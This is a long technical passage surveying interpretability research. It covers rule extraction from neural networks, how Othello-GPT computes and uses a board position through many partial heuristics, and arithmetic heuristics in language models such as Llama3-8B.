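A researcher can write rules that predict a unit's state from the units in the previous layer. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) used rules of the form "at least 2 of these 3 conditions hold". Such a rule suits a unit that sums weighted inputs, because several combinations of inputs can turn the unit on. For each unit, they searched for the rule that minimised the sum of the rule's error and a penalty for its complexity.

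Odense and d'Avila Garcez found that rules using as few as 3 of 128 units were often more than 99% accurate at the final step, where the network turns its last hidden layer into an answer. In the inner layers, they often found no rule that was both simple and accurate, and they suggest that rules may never work as a general way to explain a network's internal logic. The difference between layers fits the digit trees, since the last step starts from units that already separate the classes.

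Another approach works backwards from the answer, so that it needs rules only for the conditions that later rules use. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) illustrates it with a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A tree fitted to the second hidden layer gives the answer 0 if the first unit's value is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise. The program then fits a tree that uses the first hidden layer to predict whether that value is at most −0.372, and explains the conditions in this new tree from the inputs. The resulting chain of rules follows the network's layers. So far Trieu and Son have tested the method on two synthetic data sets.

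Such a chain can be much less accurate than its links. Suppose it has ten links, and each is right for 95% of images when its input is right. If their errors are independent, all ten are right for only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of images, and each link would have to be right about 99.5% of the time for the whole chain to reach 95%. If every link failed on the same images, the whole chain would be right for 95% of images, and if no two links failed on the same image, it would be right for 50%. A wrong link doesn't always produce a wrong answer, because later layers sometimes correct earlier errors.

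### Substituting each layer's rules into the next

Even with a chain of rules about hidden units, a reader doesn't know what the network does with its inputs. The classical solution, substitution, replaces each condition on a hidden unit with the rules that explain it until only conditions on the inputs are left. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended substitution from networks with one hidden layer to deeper ones. It fits trees backwards through the network, as Trieu and Son's program does, and then merges them.

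The merging ran out of memory or exceeded a 24-hour limit in 46% of 141 runs on five small networks. One of these networks, with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units, only had to tell the digit 1 from other digits. DeepRED finished 4 of 21 runs on it, all after Zilke and colleagues had removed the less important pixels.

DeepRED did better on a hand-built network with eight inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, it recovered rules that matched the network perfectly. A tree fitted only to the network's answers did no better than guessing, so the hidden layers provided information that the examples alone did not. But substitution removes the intermediate results, which leaves 128 rules with eight conditions each. A chain that keeps those results needs only seven comparisons of two values: four on pairs of inputs, two on the results of those,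 and one on the last two results.

The cost of merging comes from the number of ways in which rules can combine. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, give an example that judges whether a tomato is ripe. Let $r$ be 1 for a red tomato and 0 for a yellow one, and let $s$ be 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. After some simplification, the two hidden units are

$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3r + s - 3), \qquad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(r + s - 1),$$

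and the network answers "ripe" when $n_1 + n_2$ is at least 1. Both units follow the same two rules: if the tomato is red, output $s$, and if it is yellow, output 0. That makes four combinations, but two of them require the tomato to be red and yellow at once. Of the other two, the red case gives $2s$, so the tomato is ripe if it is medium or big, and the yellow case gives 0, so it isn't.

A unit with $p$ inputs and $n$ rules per input can have $n^p$ combinations of rules, which is almost ten million for ten inputs with five rules each. Lal and Mithal avoid checking them all by listing the features in every rule in a fixed order, such as colour before size. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, and a program can merge sorted lists of rules without trying every pair. This leaves at most $pn$ combined rules, or 50 in the example. However, a rule about size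 alone has to appear separately for each colour, which makes the final list longer than necessary.

The full list of rules always agrees with the network, but it can be very long, even for networks with hidden layers of six and three units. One network predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with 85.4% accuracy. Its list has 12,802 rules for the answer "yes", although the training data contain only 1,793 distinct cases of people who earn that much. Keeping only the rules that apply to at least one training record leaves 553, which agree with the network on 99.2% of test records. For a network that rates cars, the same reduction leaves 163 of 182 rules and 94.5% agreement. Agreement is only 53.8% on the cars that the network rates wrongly, so the shorter list is least reliable for explaining the network's mistakes.

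Rules fitted to examples have no such guarantee of agreement. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that checking whether a rule made of linear inequalities holds for every input to a ReLU network is co-NP-hard. No known method is therefore fast in all cases, so most researchers measure agreement on a sample of inputs.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces a method called ECLAIRE that avoids this multiplication of rules. If a rule has three conditions on hidden units and each condition expands into ten rules, DeepRED has to combine them in up to 1,000 ways. ECLAIRE instead fits one tree to predict, directly from the inputs, whether all three conditions hold together. It does this separately for each hidden layer, then pools the resulting rules and predicts by vote. Errors therefore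 don't pass from one layer's rules to the next, but the final rules don't describe how one hidden layer produces another.

### Rules without links

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) drops layer-by-layer substitution altogether. Its program picks one layer and looks for units that separate a class from the others. For each unit, it finds the threshold with the highest purity, which is the share of the class's inputs above the threshold plus the share of all other inputs below it. A perfect unit scores 2, and a useless one scores about 1. The program turns the best units into yes/no conditions, records which combinations of them occur in the class, and shortens the list with a decision tree. Finally, it tries to explain the conditions in terms of the input.

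The table compares the methods on two problems. The first is a harder version of XOR, with ten random numbers, only two of which matter. The second, MAGIC, is to distinguish gamma rays from other particles in telescope data. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the network.

| Method | XOR: rules | XOR: accuracy | XOR: agreement | MAGIC: rules | MAGIC: accuracy | MAGIC: agreement |
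|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tree fitted to the network's answers | 1 | 52.6% | 53.0% | 58 | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| DeepRED (faster version) | 9,150 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 5,143 | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| ECLAIRE | 87 | 91.8% | 91.4% | 396 | 84.6% | 87.4% |
| NeuroLogic | 11 | 89.6% | 90.3% | 6 | 84.6% | 90.8% |

ECLAIRE is clearly better than DeepRED on both problems, but looking inside the network doesn't always help. On a larger set of particle data, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that ECLAIRE needed 1,485 rules to agree with the network 94.6% of the time, while a tree fitted only to the network's answers reached 94.1% with 151 rules. On a problem with 26 letters, ECLAIRE agreed with the network 55.7% of the time, the simple tree 60.3%, and DeepRED 4%, which is what guessing would give.

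NeuroLogic's rule counts are much lower, but Geng and colleagues' claim that its rules are also far shorter seems to compare a total with an average. They give ECLAIRE's average rule length on XOR as 263 conditions. At the average of three conditions per rule that Espinosa Zarlenga's team reported, ECLAIRE's 87 rules would have about 261 conditions altogether, so 263 looks like a total. NeuroLogic's figure of 6.8 can't be a total, because it has about 11 rules and each needs at least one condition.

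Because NeuroLogic needs only the activity of one layer, it also works on transformers. Geng and colleagues applied it to a version of DistilBERT trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. DistilBERT is a language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters. Rules based on layer 1 were right for 38.92% of tweets. Accuracy rose to 62.84% at layer 3 and 80.58% at layer 6, almost the same as the model's own 80.59%. The layer 6 rules consist of 114 combinations, most with four to six conditions. As in the digit networks, the classes are much easier to separate in the later layers, and the rules take the model's own activity as input.

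To relate the rules to words, Geng and colleagues masked one word of a tweet at a time and checked which rules stopped applying. In the first two layers, the main rule for sadness depended mostly on common words such as "the" and "of". By the last two, it depended largely on words such as "sad", "depression" and "lost". They then used the words they had found to detect sad tweets. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard dictionary of emotional words. The words probably capture only part of what the layer 6 rules detect.

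## Othello-GPT: a board position computed from many local rules

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Anyone can work out the correct board position after each move and compare it with the contents of a layer. This makes an account of its layers easier to check than an account of a tweet or image classifier, where nobody can say exactly what the middle layers should contain. Researchers have traced a rule in Othello-GPT's early layers that is sometimes wrong, and followed its errors to the later layers that correct them.

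### The game and the model

Two players, black and white, play Othello on an 8 by 8 board. The game starts with four discs on the central squares. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line (a row, column or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's own. Every disc trapped this way changes colour, and one move can flip discs in several directions. A player with no such move misses a turn. Discs never leave the board, so a game has at most 60 moves.

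Flipping makes it hard to work out the position from a list of moves. A square is occupied once someone has played there, but the colour of its disc depends on every later flip, and each flip depended on the colours of other discs at the time.

In 2022 Li and others trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games in which both players chose at random among their legal moves. The model has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, and about 25 million weights. It takes a list of the squares played so far and gives each square a score as the next move. The training data contain no colours, no rules and no picture of a board. Because the games are random, the best possible prediction gives equal probability to every legal move and zero probability to all others.

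Othello-GPT's top choice is almost always a legal move. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) tested the model on about a thousand games and found that its top choice was illegal only 0.007% of the time. But the model also gives some probability to illegal moves it doesn't rank first. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) added up the probability of all illegal moves and found that the total rises as the board fills, to 7.1% at move 58.

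### Evidence that the model builds a board

To look for a board inside the model, researchers train a linear probe for each square, a classifier that predicts what is on the square from weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, report that the first linear probes, which labelled each square black, white or empty, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda and others then changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", where "mine" is the colour of the player about to move, and accuracy rose above 99% from the end of layer 4 onwards. These labels suit the task because the same rules for legal moves then work for both players.

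A probe could score fairly well even if the model ignored flips, since many discs still have the colour they started with. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier given who placed each disc but nothing about flips gets about 80% of squares right, while a probe on layer 6 gets 98.6%, so the model must keep track of flips.

Othello-GPT also uses the board position it computes to choose moves. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited the residual stream so that one square changed from "mine" to "theirs" or "empty". They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and found almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. They tried many edit strengths for each position, so the result shows that a suitable edit exists, but not that any reasonable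 edit would work.

Singh and colleagues checked whether the model keeps a second copy of the board. They erased the directions that their probe used at layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, no better than guessing among three labels, so there is no other copy that a linear probe can detect.

The model mostly finishes computing the board position around layer 5 and works out which moves are legal in later layers, but the two stages aren't sharply separated. Even in early layers, illegal moves to empty squares next to a disc tend to score higher than other illegal moves. Every legal move must be next to a disc, though that alone doesn't make a move legal.

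### One rule followed through the layers

Singh and colleagues extend 2024 work by Lin and others, who proposed that Othello-GPT has learned "a bag of heuristics". On this view, the model computes the position by combining many rules, each about a small part of the board and each right often but not always, rather than by using a single procedure for flipping discs. Lin's team could not rule out that the model also contains a compact algorithm.

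Discs never leave the board, so the model can identify occupied squares by tracking which squares have been played, without heuristics. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a research note from the project, describes how the token for each move marks the square just played and how attention heads in layer 0 pass this information to later moves.

Colours are harder to compute. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces a rule that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, so the four squares run down from the top edge. The label is "theirs" because the model is predicting the next move, so the player who just played A4 is now the opponent. The rule doesn't need to check D4 because it is one of the four central squares, which are never empty.

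The trace begins at the sixth move of one game. After layer 0, the probe gives C4 about equal chances of being "mine" and "theirs". After layer 1, it correctly classifies C4 as "theirs". Most of the change comes from the MLP layer, where a handful of neurons, including neuron 421, contribute the most. Neuron 421's output weights write "not mine" into the residual stream for B4, C4 and D4. It fires partly because of the A4 token and partly because of a layer 0 neuron that detects A4.

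These inputs would make neuron 421 fire even if B4 were empty, but neuron 377 in layer 0 prevents this. When someone plays A4 before B4, neuron 377 turns on and sends neuron 421 a negative signal larger than the positive one from the A4 detector. If B4 came earlier, three attention heads carry that information to the position of A4 and switch neuron 377 off, so neuron 421 can fire. The rule therefore combines chaining with a gate. The note does not trace the corresponding check on C4.

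The rule depends on which squares are occupied but not on the colours of the discs. This is a serious gap because a disc on A4 may trap discs along the top row or a diagonal and leave the column unchanged. In 13 of 50 test games, B4 or C4 was not "theirs" after a move on A4. In six of these, one of the two squares was empty, and neuron 421 correctly stayed off. In the other seven, at least one was "mine", and the neuron fired anyway.

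Later layers corrected the board in all seven games, by layer 4 at the latest. In one game, C4 read as "theirs" after layer 1, was unclear after layer 2 and read as "mine" after layer 3. In another, both B4 and C4 were wrong after layer 2, unclear after layer 3 and right after layer 4. The note does not identify the parts whose contributions outweigh neuron 421's.

Even when the rule is right, as in the traced example, it explains only 20–25% of the change at C4, by the note's estimate. That estimate is the product of two shares: neuron 421 accounts for about 37% of the change, and the signal that A4 was just played accounts for about 60% of the neuron's activity. The next two neurons supply another 30% of the MLP layer's direct contribution. They also fire rarely and push several squares in the same column towards "theirs".

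### Why the model can't reuse its finished boards

A person following a game would keep one board and update it after each move with a single procedure, flipping the discs that the new move traps. Othello-GPT cannot work this way because of how information moves through a transformer.

When a layer processes move 20, it can read the residual streams of earlier moves only as they were before that layer. For example, layer 3 can read what layers 0 to 2 computed at move 19. If the board after move 19 is complete only at the end of layer 5, only layers 6 and 7 can use it for move 20. Even if each update took just one layer, eight layers could make only eight updates in a row, while a game can have 60 moves.

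The model therefore has to work from partly computed boards. A unit that computed flips exactly would need the correct colours as input, and those depend on earlier flips. The A4 rule needs only a list of occupied squares, which layer 0 can supply, so it gives a rough answer early that later layers can improve.

Neuron 421 works only for one column, so the model needs other neurons for other places. A general rule for the whole board would still need a separate copy for each place where it might apply, because the model has to process every square in parallel. This limits how much a general rule would save. A tidier method may still be possible. The model could, for instance, finish processing one half of the board before the other, although that would waste capacity when all the play is in one half.

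Maar found one way attention heads use the unfinished boards. Most heads read either the moves of the player about to move or those of the opponent. For each square, they roughly average the colours recorded at earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves at which the disc flipped. In one example, before layer 1's attention heads, the board wrongly showed D3 as "theirs" at position 19. The disc had flipped at position 16, and the heads used this to change the label to "mine". A neuron in the same layer then correctly flipped the disc again because of the latest move.

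Maar tested this account by predicting the colours after the attention heads had run, using only a few directions from each earlier board. Over 64,000 games, the predictions matched the actual readings for 82% of occupied squares, each of which has two possible colours. For some combinations of layer, move and square, agreement reached 97%. Maar describes the account as a rough approximation of something more complicated. It suggests one way the model could recover from a misfiring rule, because a wrong label at one move is weighed against labels from about ten others.

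### Neurons that recognise legal moves

Many neurons in the second half of the network respond to patterns that make a move legal. Each pattern is a line made up of an empty square, then one or more of "theirs", then one of "mine". A corner square has 18 such patterns, because lines run from it in three directions and each can have between one and six discs to flip. The whole board has 1,036 patterns, including 76 that start from the four central squares, where no one can ever play.

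The 2024 team tested each MLP neuron as a detector of these patterns in 60,000 positions. They found 610 neurons that each matched a set of patterns making the same move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all the patterns. If that percentage is out of the full 1,036, they covered about 81% of the patterns that can occur in play. Coverage rose to 90.6% of the total when the team included neurons that respond to more than one move and lowered the F1 threshold to 0.9.

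Such a neuron is an OR of ANDs. It fires if any of its patterns is present, and a pattern is present only if every square in it has the right contents. When the neuron fires, it adds to the score of the one move that its patterns make legal.

Ablation confirms this, but the effects are small. When the team removed pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 one at a time, the probability of the matching move fell by 1.5% on average, while that of other squares rose by 0.03%. One would expect a small effect if several neurons support the same move.

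Pattern neurons in the last layer instead suppress legal moves. Removing one raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. According to the team, the model has to give all legal moves equal probability, so the last layer lowers the scores of moves that would otherwise score too high because several patterns support them. Someone who knew only when these neurons fire would probably guess that they promote the move.

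The team also found neurons that respond mostly to the number of moves played. Edge and corner squares are more likely to be legal late in the game, so such a neuron could adjust their scores without using information about the board position. The team did not work out how the model uses these neurons.

### Decision trees for single neurons

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by fitting, for each neuron, a decision tree that predicts how strongly it responds. The tree can test the contents of any square, which square was just played and which discs just flipped, with at most four tests on any path. Each path that ends in a high value is an AND of its test results, and the OR combines these paths. A typical path is "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", which makes C0 a legal move along a diagonal.

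The measure of a tree's fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in a neuron's activity that the tree predicts. In layer 5, the trees for 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%) had an $R^2$ above 0.7. Good fits were most common in layers 5 and 6. The limit of four questions excludes some simple rules. A pattern that flips $n$ discs has $n + 2$ conditions, so a single path can describe one or two flips but not three or more. By this count, 596 of the 1,036 patterns fit within the limit.

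In the first test, Singh and colleagues replaced every neuron above the 0.7 threshold with its tree, in several layers at once, and ran the model. It still predicted legal moves accurately. Setting the same neurons to their average values hurt its predictions much more, especially in layers 5 and 6. The test left out the last layer, where simple rules do not explain the neurons well.

The test was not very demanding, because the neurons without good trees continued to work as before and the trees took the true board as their input. Trees in the early layers might therefore have supplied correct information that the model had not yet worked out. The team also tried trees that used the model's own representation of the board. These fitted about as well, but the interventions used the true board.

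The second, more specific test used two three-square patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column. Either pattern makes a move to that square legal. The team removed the neurons whose trees matched one pattern. The move should then become less probable when that pattern makes it legal, but not when only the other pattern does.

| Effect on the legal move | All 60 squares: matching pattern | All 60 squares: other pattern | 48 outer squares: matching pattern | 48 outer squares: other pattern |
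|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Average fall in logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Share of cases below 10% of original probability | 0.287 | 0.094 | 0.344 | 0.079 |
| Share of cases below 5% of original probability | 0.191 | 0.062 | 0.239 | 0.040 |
| Share of cases below 1% of original probability | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

The abstract gives the difference as "approximately 5-10 fold". This fits only the two strictest measures on the 48 outer squares, where the ratios are about 6 and 10. On all 60 squares, the ratios for the same measures are about 3 and 4. Probability falls only about twice as much on either set of squares. The team added the 48-square version after results on the 12 squares around the centre were weak.

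The consistent direction of the effect supports the rules that the trees describe. But even on the outer squares, the move kept more than 1% of its original probability in about 92% of cases. Singh and colleagues accept that other mechanisms must also support these moves.

### Two results that fit the rules less well

Maar tested a stricter version of the idea, in which individual neurons carry out the exact flipping rule. Each of his rules specified a disc at the end of a line, a direction and the number of discs to flip. He assigned a neuron to a rule if the neuron was clearly more active when the rule applied. At each move, he kept only the neurons whose rules applied and fixed all the others in the layer at their average activations. If the hypothesis were right, the correct discs should still have flipped.

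The remaining neurons did no better than a baseline with every neuron fixed at its average, except in later layers, where the procedure left many neurons in place. Maar had expected success because two flips he had examined by hand each came from a single neuron with the expected weights. He calls the failure mild evidence against interpretable rules in single neurons, but warns that his criterion for assigning neurons was loose and his code may contain a bug.

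The result is stronger evidence against exact rules than against rough ones. Neuron 421 would fail as an exact flipping rule because it does not check colours, and even in its best example it contributes less than half of the change. Keeping only the neurons with a perfect description would remove most of the partial rules that a bag of heuristics relies on. The result does still show that a few well-chosen examples are poor evidence about a whole layer.

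*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) studies a smaller model with six layers, trained on a 6 by 6 board. Zhang replaced each MLP layer in turn with a transcoder and fitted decision trees to the transcoder's features. With any one transcoder in place, the model's accuracy on legal moves stayed above 99%. But the share of features that a tree described almost perfectly fell steeply with depth.

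| Layer | Features tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

A typical feature in layer 0 is active until someone plays on a particular square. Zhang also showed that such features can affect the output. He replaced the feature for "the last move was 32" with the one for "the last move was 18", and the probability of the square that would have been legal only if the last move had been 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. All six of his interventions come from a single game.

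Singh and colleagues found their best rules late in the network, which seems to contradict this trend, but the two studies measured different things. Singh's team described the model's own neurons, while Zhang described features of a replacement network. Zhang's trees could use up to ten questions, drawn from about 700 descriptors. Many of these descriptors concern the history of moves, which suits the simple features of layer 0. Singh's 320 descriptors cover the current board and the latest move, which suits neurons that detect legal moves. Singh's standard, an $R^2$ of 0.7 for the strength of a response, is also much less strict than Zhang's F1 of 0.99 for whether a feature is on.

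The layers don't correspond either. Layer 5 is the last layer of Zhang's model but the sixth of eight in Othello-GPT, and Singh's team excluded their last layer. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of Zhang's decline comes between layers 0 and 1. With the looser threshold, the share falls until layer 3 and then recovers to 70.8%. Zhang adds that many of these trees in the later layers are too deep and complicated for a person to understand.

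### One board or only heuristics

Researchers still disagree about whether Othello-GPT has one coherent model of the board. Lee and colleagues argue that it does, and that the board has more structure than a set of separate labels. An ordinary probe needs 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Their version gives each square $s$ a vector $r_s$ and each label $c$ a vector $f_c$, and computes

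$$\text{score}(s, c) = r_s^{\top} B f_c,$$

where the matrix $B$ comes from the residual stream and records which label belongs to which square. This probe reaches the same 99% accuracy with 56,582 numbers instead of 98,304. The 192 directions of the ordinary probe can also be recovered from it almost exactly, which suggests that they are parts of one shared scheme.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line flip, so the same moves can lead to different boards. Edits based on a probe for one game worked almost as well on the other, so the mixed model had not built two separate boards. A small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers handled the squares where the games conflict. Pushing this circuit in one direction or the other changed which game's rules the model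 followed. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, Othello's share of the probability rose from 0.48 to 0.68 or fell to 0.01, depending on the direction.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) studies seven language models trained on Othello and also argues that they learn a representation of the board. Zhang cites the paper in support of local heuristics, but it concludes the opposite.

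These findings are compatible with the A4 rule because they concern how the model stores and uses the board, while the bag of heuristics concerns how the model computes it. Many unreliable rules can update the same board, as neuron 421 does when it changes three squares at once.

The sharper challenge comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). Vafa and colleagues gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained Othello models further on small samples of labelled games. A model that organises its knowledge by board should give the same answer when two lists of moves lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.703, and an identical transformer with no earlier Othello training scored 0.708. The transformer with earlier training was also more likely to treat different boards alike, especially boards with the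 same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such models recover "enough of" the board to find legal moves but do not use it as a basis for new tasks.

This experiment measures what a trained model easily learns next, so it can miss a board that the model uses for its original task. The edits by Lee's team are more direct evidence on whether the model uses such a board. Still, with 99% accuracy per square, all 64 squares would be right only $0.99^{64} \approx 53\%$ of the time if errors were independent. A model can work with a partly wrong board as long as the errors rarely affect which moves are legal.

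How reliably Othello-GPT follows the rules also depends on the games it was trained on. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others on a version trained on championship games. It could accept a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these faults.

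Results from chess give less support to the idea of a single board. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and played against them with legal moves chosen to provoke illegal replies. They were able to make every model fail. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of games against the strongest attack. When the opponent instead chose moves to make the board probe as wrong as possible, the model failed in 54% of games, compared with 67% against random moves. If the model had relied on the board that the probe reads, this attack should have done better than random play. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board plays no causal role in most of their models, whereas in Othello-GPT changing the probed board does change the moves.

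## Arithmetic in language models: partial rules that add up to an answer

Arithmetic is as easy to check as Othello, and it lets researchers study models trained on ordinary text instead of a single game. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether such models follow a general procedure, like column subtraction, or recall memorised answers. They concluded that the models do something in between. Many units each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of a set of possible answers. They call this a "bag of heuristics", as Lin's team did with Othello-GPT.

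The models tested were GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and two sizes of Llama 3 (2024), with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. All four are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Each had to complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =" without writing out any steps. The numbers in the prompts ran from 0 to 300, and every answer was a single token. Llama3-8B got 95% of the answers right, Pythia 43% and GPT-J 37%. Pythia and GPT-J both did best on whole-number division, where half of the problems have the answer 0. The results below are for Llama3-8B unless another model is named.

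### The path of "226 - 68 ="

The prompt has four tokens, and the model predicts the answer at the last one, the equals sign. To find which parts of the model affect the answer, Nikankin and colleagues patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They measured how much probability shifted from 158 to 38.

The first MLP layer adds information about each number at that number's position. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy information to the equals sign. The head in layer 2 copies the operation, the one in layer 15 copies the second number, and the one in layer 16 copies the first. Blocking earlier heads from bringing other information to the copied positions left the circuit working as well as before. Each of the three heads therefore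 copies facts about a single token, and the subtraction must happen at the equals sign.

The middle and late MLP layers do most of that computation. A linear probe can read the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards. Even then, the answer forms gradually. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) trained similar probes on Llama3-8B, and probe accuracy passed 50% at layer 19 and peaked at 92% at layer 29.

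A circuit with a few attention heads and all the MLP layers has a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four operations. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs 20. From layer 16 onwards, the circuit still works well with only the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total.

The measure behind these figures is lenient. Nikankin and colleagues divide the right answer's logit by the highest logit of any token, then correct for a baseline. If the right answer is 158, a circuit that gives 158 a logit of 19 and 168 a logit of 20 would answer wrongly but still have a ratio of 0.95 before the correction.

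### How weak rules single out one number

Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is strongly active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Its activity alone doesn't distinguish 158 from the 30 other numbers in the range. The table below is an invented illustration of how several such rules could together single out 158. Each rule gives one point to every number that fits it.

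| Invented rule for 226 − 68 | 155 | 158 | 164 | 168 | 188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even minus even is even | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last digits 6 and 8 give a last digit of 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainders 1 and 2 on division by 3 give remainder 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No other number gets four points. If each point adds 5 to a number's logit, 158 is $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable as any number with three points. Adding to logits multiplies probabilities, so several rules that each fit many numbers can together act almost like a logical AND.

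Removing a rule may leave the answer unchanged or make it ambiguous. Without the rule about even numbers, 158 still scores highest, because every number that ends in 8 is even. Without the rule about remainders, 158 ties with 168 and 178.

Nikankin and colleagues found five kinds of rule in the neurons of language models. A neuron may respond to a range of values, a remainder, a pattern of digits (such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place), or two identical numbers in the problem. The fifth kind appears in division, where some neurons favour a small set of unrelated answers. One subtraction neuron in layer 29 responds when the answer is divisible by 8, and the answers it promotes most include 192, 384 and 288. Another responds when both numbers in the problem are the same and promotes the answer 0.

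These rules are either direct or indirect. A direct rule depends on both numbers, and its neuron raises the scores of answers that fit the rule. An indirect rule depends on one number, and its neuron usually produces output that later layers can use. For instance, one neuron in layer 16 responds to small numbers in an addition, but the tokens whose scores it raises most include 922, 169 and 41, which have no obvious connection with small numbers.

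Direct rules combine by adding to the same logits, as in the table. Indirect rules have to form chains. For example, a later neuron could combine "the first number is between 200 and 250" and "the second is between 50 and 100" into "the difference is between 100 and 200". Nikankin and colleagues infer this role from the neurons' outputs. Their experiments remove groups of neurons but don't trace signals from one neuron to the next, so it is less certain that indirect rules form chains than that direct rules add up.

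The direct rules may not explain how the model subtracts, even if they are correct and affect the output. A neuron that responds when the answer is divisible by 8 needs some information about the answer, and by layer 29 a probe can already read the answer in most cases, so the neuron may be strengthening an answer that earlier layers have worked out. The neurons in layers 16 to 18 matter more for explaining subtraction, because they are the first to receive both numbers.

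### Matching neurons to rules and removing them

Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that matches neurons to rules by comparing two lists of prompts. The first contains every prompt to which a rule applies. The second is equally long and contains the prompts on which a neuron is most active or, for a direct rule, most strongly promotes the right answer. If the lists overlap by at least 60%, the neuron gets the rule's label. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons received at least one label.

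The significance of a 60% overlap depends on the rule. A tenth of numbers end in 8, so an unrelated neuron would match that rule about 10% of the time. But it would match "the first number is even" about 50% of the time, because half of all numbers are even. The team chose the threshold by estimating false matches and missed matches by hand, because there is no list of correct labels to check against.

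Removing the neurons gives stronger evidence. In one test, the team set all the neurons with a given label to zero and gave the model 100 prompts that fitted the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on the others fell by less. This partial fall is consistent with the invented table, because other rules still support the right answer. The fall may also be limited because many neurons don't respond to some of the prompts that their labels cover.

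In a second test, the team used a prompt's numbers and answer to list the rules that should apply to it, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. The labels therefore help predict which neurons the model needs for a particular problem. Huang and colleagues found no such causal evidence for the labels on GPT-2 XL neurons.

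Neither test shows that the rules could replace the neurons. The faithfulness of 0.96 is for a circuit of real neurons, each responding with its exact strength. Singh's team replaced Othello-GPT's neurons with decision trees and ran the model, but Nikankin and colleagues did not try the same with their heuristics.

Their explanation of wrong answers is also tentative. They expected the model might fail on problems to which too few rules apply, but in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average. The two groups differed in these neurons' total push toward the right answer, which was slightly greater when the model succeeded. A list of rules doesn't include the size of each push, so it isn't enough to predict which problems the model will get wrong.

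The team also examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals during training to see whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They found no sign of one. The final set of neurons formed gradually, and even at the first checkpoint they tested, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Pythia is a weak test case, though, because it still got only 4% of subtractions right at the end of training.

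### Addition by rotation

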